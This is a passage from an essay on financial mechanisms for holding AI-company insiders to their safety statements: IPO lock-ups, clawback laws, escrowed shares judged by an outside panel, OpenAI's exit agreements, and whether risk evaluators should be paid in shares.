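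The first group was employees, executives and directors, excluding the founders. Each could sell up to 10% of their locked shares on the first day. Other holders with less than 0.5% of the company could start selling in mid-December, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). Larger holders and the seven co-founders have to wait up to 365 days to sell some of their shares. The industrial partners that bought $26 billion of shares privately have no lock-up, according to *Anthropic-Aktie zu 83 Dollar*, but securities law still restricts their resales, according to Financial Express.

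The founders' lock-up has exceptions too. Each founder planned to sell about $260 million of shares in the offering and keep a stake worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Under the preliminary prospectus, as Financial Express described it, the founders could sell up to 29% of their locked shares after the first-quarter results or 180 days, whichever came first. That would be more than $5 billion of shares for each founder about six months after the listing. Elon Musk accepted a stricter lock-up when SpaceX went public in June 2026, which bars him from selling for 366 days with no early release (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026)).

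Anthropic also restricts how its employees sell their shares. Mint reports that they have one more chance to sell fairly freely, when another 35% of their shares are released with the annual results, and must then use trading plans under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1. Employees with such plans set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many Anthropic employees must wait 60 days after setting up a plan before the first sale, twice the SEC's minimum for ordinary staff. Most large technology companies require these plans only of senior people.

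These plans make it harder to trade on inside information. An engineer who learns that a published safety test never took place cannot sell all her shares the next day. But if she set up her plan before she found out, her scheduled sales can go ahead while the public still believes the test took place.

Anthropic's schedule serves the share market by spreading out sales that might otherwise push down the price. Gulf News reports that the shares fell by as much as 10% before trading opened on the second day, amid fears of heavy selling by insiders. None of the reported release dates depends on whether a safety statement was true. If a false statement made at the time of the listing were not exposed until 2028, every insider would already have been free to sell.

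### Release after a finding of truth

A safety lock-up would tie the release of shares to a finding that named statements were true. No AI developer is publicly known to have one, so what follows is hypothetical.

The person who approves a statement would lock some of her own shares when the developer publishes it, and forfeit them if an independent panel found it false. The main question is what fraction of her shares to lock, and the earlier rule that the stake must exceed b/p gives the answer. Let P be the share price while investors believe the statement, and d the part of that price that depends on a lie. If she sells all her other shares before the panel rules, the lie gains her d/P of the value of her holding. The locked fraction, f, must therefore satisfy

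f > d/(pP)

At a share price of $83, of which $5 depends on the lie, d/P is about 6%. If the panel has an 80% chance of exposing a lie, locking 7.5% of her shares is enough. If the chance is 20%, she must lock 30%. At 5% she would have to lock 120%, so no lock-up can work. These fractions are the same for a founder with $18 billion of shares and a manager with $3 million, but they don't include anything else the person gains from lying, such as a promotion.

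Suppose the executive has 2 million shares and locks up 200,000 of them, worth $16.6 million, to back the earlier statement that outside biologists tested the model before its release. If the statement is false, she gains $10 million but loses an average of $13.3 million. If it is true and the panel has a 1% chance of wrongly ruling it false, she loses an average of $166,000. She can sell the other 1.8 million shares on the normal schedule.

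| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer publishes the statement and names the executive who approved it. She transfers 200,000 shares to an escrow agent |
| 1 June 2027 | The developer must have given the panel the laboratory's results, invoices and access logs |
| 1 March 2028 | The panel rules. If the statement was true, the agent returns 100,000 shares. If it was false, a biosecurity charity receives all 200,000 |
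| 1 September 2028 | The agent returns the other 100,000 shares, unless new evidence has led the panel to reopen the case |
| 1 March 2029 | If the panel has never ruled, the agent returns all the shares, unless the executive or the developer withheld records |

In the earlier escrow, the developer got its deposit back if nobody made a claim. Here the executive gets nothing back before 2029 unless the panel finds that her statement was true, so she has a reason to keep good records and make sure the company hands them over.

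The lock-up should cover only the few people who approve a statement. If it covered the whole staff, an engineer who exposed a false statement would cost herself and all her colleagues money. Underwriters can often waive ordinary lock-ups, but they should have no power to waive this one.

A public offering is a natural time to introduce a safety lock-up, because insiders already sign lock-up agreements then and underwriters can insist on terms. The next opportunity may be OpenAI's offering, which Altman said the company had delayed to address safety concerns, according to Business Today.

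### Clawback laws

The United States has two main federal clawback rules for executives of listed companies, and the United Kingdom has much broader ones for banks.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Section 304 (2002) | SEC Rule 10D-1 (adopted 2022) | UK bank pay rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Current and former executive officers | Staff whose work materially affects the bank's risks |
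| Trigger | An accounting restatement that results from misconduct | A required accounting restatement, even after an honest mistake | Misbehaviour, material error or a material failure of risk management |
| Recoverable pay | Bonuses, incentive pay and share awards received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out, and profits on share sales in that period | The excess incentive pay that the wrong figures produced over the previous three financial years | An appropriate part of a bonus, generally for at least seven years after the award |
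| Who must act | The SEC | The company, or the exchange can delist it | The bank, under its regulators' supervision |

A restatement is a correction of a company's published accounts. A false safety statement does not by itself require one, so it triggers neither American rule. A developer could falsely claim that biologists had tested a model and still report its revenue, costs and profits correctly. It might have to restate its accounts if it had hidden an incident and failed to record the money it was likely to owe the victims, but any clawback would then result from the accounting error rather than the false safety statement.

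Section 304 can be severe when it applies. In 2007 William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to a $468 million settlement over backdated share options. It was the first settlement with an individual under the section. Courts have since held that Section 304 applies even to executives who took no part in the misconduct, but only the SEC can enforce it.

Rule 10D-1 applies only to pay that depends on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price, so it can exclude large awards to AI executives. Dario Amodei received 1,717,000 share units in 2025, worth about $143 million at the offering price. The units vest, or become his, over time, and vesting also required Anthropic's registration statement to take effect (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026)). Neither condition is a financial measure, so Rule 10D-1 would not require Anthropic to recover the units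 even if it restated its accounts. The Financial Express report doesn't mention any safety condition.

The British rules are much closer to what a safety clawback would need. Banks must defer part of senior staff's bonuses for years, and must be able to cancel the deferred part and recover what they have already paid. In October 2025 the regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bankers to four years, but the grounds for recovery remain broad.

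Jes Staley, who ran Barclays, lost shares over what was in effect a false statement. In 2019 he approved a letter from the bank to the Financial Conduct Authority that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The regulator found in 2023 that he had recklessly misled it, and Barclays then announced he would forfeit or be ineligible for £17.8 million of pay. In 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles in finance. Barclays had frozen his unvested shares, so it didn't have to recover the money from him four years after the letter.

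An American company can also adopt a broader clawback than the law requires. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, its board took back about $69 million from the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run its branches. The board did so even though the bank had not restated its financial statements. Much of this was unvested shares and unexercised options.

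No AI developer is publicly known to link pay to the truth of its safety statements. Microsoft came somewhat close in 2024, when it tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on cybersecurity. But an executive could meet the security targets and still mislead the public about them.

### What happened when companies adopted clawbacks

Before 2023 most American companies with clawbacks had adopted them voluntarily, so researchers could compare these companies with similar ones that had none. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that restatements became less common after companies adopted clawbacks. Auditors also charged these companies lower fees and finished their reports sooner. Companies that choose a clawback may already be improving their accounts in other ways, which matching them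 with similar companies cannot fully rule out.

*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (2015), by the same researchers, found that after companies voluntarily adopted clawbacks, managers relied less on accounting estimates to make profits look better, but more on real business decisions such as cutting research spending. Such decisions are harder to challenge because a company may cut research for good reasons. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. Profits and share performance improved at first, but the improvement reversed after three years.

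Some of the drop in restatements may also come from executives resisting corrections. In an experiment published in *The Accounting Review* in 2015, Jonathan Pyzoha asked financial reporting executives how they would respond to an auditor who wanted a restatement. Under a clawback rule, those with more incentive pay at stake were less willing to agree, although a high-quality auditor reduced the effect.

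Both side effects would be a problem for AI developers. An executive who stood to lose shares over a false safety statement might replace it with a vague one, much as managers switched to methods that auditors could not easily challenge. She might also fight an evaluator's finding that she would otherwise have accepted. If fewer safety statements proved false after a developer adopted a clawback, the statements might have become more accurate or vaguer, or executives might have become better at resisting evaluators.

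### Getting the shares back

In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, the law might block a safety clawback of vested shares, because an employer generally cannot take back wages it has paid and a court might treat the shares as wages. Unvested shares are much safer to target. In 2009 the California Supreme Court let Citigroup keep the restricted shares of an employee who had resigned before they vested, because he had not yet earned them. Federal law gives a company a strong reason to recover pay after it restates its accounts, but no such law backs a voluntary safety clawback. The employee should therefore agree to the conditions before the award, and the shares should vest only after the panel has ruled.

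Tax makes it even harder to recover vested shares. Suppose an executive receives $10 million of shares and pays half their value in tax. If the company later recovers the full $10 million, as Rule 10D-1 would require for pay it covers, she has to find $5 million elsewhere, and American law does not clearly guarantee her tax relief. Recovering only the $5 million she kept would be fairer to her, but she would then lose only what she had gained from the lie, and only if she were caught.

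A researcher could also approve a system card, move to a rival and sell her vested shares long before anyone exposed a falsehood in it. Her former employer could still sue her, as McDonald's sued its former chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, after accusing him of lying about relationships with employees. McDonald's recovered cash and shares worth $105 million in 2021, but few employees would be worth suing. Some senior executives' contracts also let them leave with more shares if they are dismissed. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, gets additional vesting if the company dismisses him without cause, according to Financial Express. If a contract like that did not count a knowingly false safety statement as cause, an executive dismissed for making one might still get the additional vesting.

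An executive could also hedge. If she bought options to sell 200,000 shares at $80 and the price fell to $40 when the panel exposed her, the options would pay $8 million, almost half of what she had locked. She could get a similar result by borrowing against her shares from a lender that had no claim on her other assets. A safety lock-up would have to prohibit both and also cover family trusts.

The threat of losing shares is less of a deterrent to a person who plans to give most of them away. If the panel's finding only sends the shares to a different charity, she loses little of her own wealth, and her reputation may matter more to her than the shares. Employees at Anthropic have pledged shares to charity, and thezvi notes that their special voting rights are almost entirely proportional to these pledges.

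The biggest obstacle may be the board, because directors may be reluctant to punish colleagues, especially if the directors approved the same statement. A clawback would also amount to an admission that the statement was false, which investors could use in a suit over the prospectus. In a 2011 article, Jesse Fried and Nitzan Shilon found that fewer than 2% of S&P 500 companies required directors to recover excess pay whether or not there had been misconduct.

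At Anthropic, Vas Narasimhan chairs the board's compensation committee and is one of two members of its safety and risk committee, according to Financial Express and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. He would therefore probably hear about a false safety statement and could act on the pay of those responsible, but he might also have overlooked the problem himself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could be a better choice, because its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The Trust elects a majority of the directors, but thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. If an outside panel's finding automatically forfeited the shares, the penalty would not depend on the board's willingness to act.

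### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also use forfeiture to keep people quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*, 2024) that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, which many had thought was already theirs.

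Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to promise not to criticise the company. He believed he was giving up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Altman then wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox later published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its organised share sales, which were almost the only way to turn the private company's equity into cash. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and told them it would not cancel their vested equity.

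OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat could silence people without being carried out. Nobody can know how many people signed and kept quiet about something important. Those under threat include the insiders who would know whether a test took place or a safeguard was switched off, so the threat lowers p for every safety statement the company makes.

A badly drafted safety clawback would let the developer punish whistleblowers. If the board could cancel an employee's shares for "conduct harmful to safety", it might use that power against someone who told an outside evaluator about a failed test. The clause should apply only to named statements that the employee approved, and only after an outside panel had ruled on them. It should protect anyone who reports a falsehood to a public authority or an evaluator, and bar the company from waiving a forfeiture in return for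 silence. Even then, whistleblowers would risk a lot, because employees who are dismissed normally lose their unvested shares.

### Should risk evaluators own shares?

Some critics argue that AI developers should pay employees who assess a model's risks only in cash. Developers pay their technical staff largely in shares, which would probably lose value if the company delayed or cancelled a model, so an evaluator who recommends a delay may lose money by doing so.

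Anthropic's shares cost $5.61 in early 2025, adjusted for a later split, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. An evaluator who received $600,000 of shares at that price would have held shares worth about $8.9 million at the offering price of $83. If her warning cut the share price by 10%, she would lose almost $890,000.

Defenders of share pay reply that this cost makes her warning more believable, because colleagues know she would not give up $890,000 over a trivial concern. Shares also make evaluators feel like part of the company, and other staff may listen to them more readily than to a separate group who gain nothing from its success. The critics answer that a company's response to a warning should depend on the evidence, not on how much money or popularity the evaluator has sacrificed. Ideally, the company would decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk. But companies do not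 always follow such plans, so it may matter whether other employees trust the person who raises the alarm.

The case for cash seems stronger, particularly when the issue is whether a safety statement is true. Warnings that cost the speaker money are persuasive partly because fewer people give them. If an evaluator stays silent to protect her shares, the public may never learn that she had doubts.

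The company could afford to pay evaluators in cash. If 50 evaluators each now receive $600,000 of shares a year, paying them cash instead would cost $30 million a year. The evaluators might object more than the company would, because anyone who had taken cash instead of the shares in early 2025 would have missed a gain of more than $8 million. Good people might choose other jobs unless the company paid them extra.

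It is also unclear who counts as an evaluator. If a team paid in cash writes a worrying report, but an executive with billions of dollars of shares decides whether to publish it, the executive still has a conflict of interest. Existing shareholders who become evaluators would have to sell their shares. Evaluators paid in cash would still depend on the company for their jobs, so cash pay works best with strong protection against dismissal.

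One suggested alternative is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then award them a huge prize. That would exclude anyone who needs a salary, and would give a company power over evaluators who were short of money. Another is to give evaluators equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and enormously beneficial. This would align their interests with the public's, but someone would have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether AI had met those conditions.

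### Shares that change hands if the company breaks its word

A more radical idea is for a company to put its own ownership at risk, because other ways of guaranteeing a promise might fail. Suppose a developer promises never to race to build the most capable model. The board and shareholders could later amend a charter that contained the promise. A nonprofit could be given control and the duty to enforce the promise, but its board could decide not to. If the developer agreed to destroy its model weights or chips if it broke the promise, a government would probably intervene, especially if creditors had not been paid. If breaking the promise sent the company's assets to its creditors instead, the company could renegotiate the debt.

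A legally more promising method is to issue shares to a trusted outsider at the start. These shares might represent 90% of the company but carry no votes and few other rights. If the company broke its promise, they would automatically become ordinary shares. The outsider would have owned them all along, so a judge would have less reason to see the conversion as an improper destruction of the other shareholders' property.

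Conditional shares of this kind are not very unusual. Anthropic's Class N shares, for example, have no votes but generally convert into voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

The difficulty is that the outsider could gain billions of dollars by interpreting the promise in a self-serving way. She could sell the company her consent to break the promise, and she might even come to hope that it would break it. Many people who could be trusted with so much power would not want it. The condition would also have to be clear enough that the shares could never convert by mistake, which is hard to achieve with a phrase like "the most capable model".

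A false safety statement could be a better trigger, because a panel can check whether biologists ran a particular test. It would also require far fewer shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 0.1% of Anthropic would be worth $1.5 billion, more than twice the $625 million minimum in the escrow example. But the new shares would dilute every existing shareholder by about 0.1%, so an executive who approved the false statement would lose no larger a fraction of her stake than shareholders who had no part in it.
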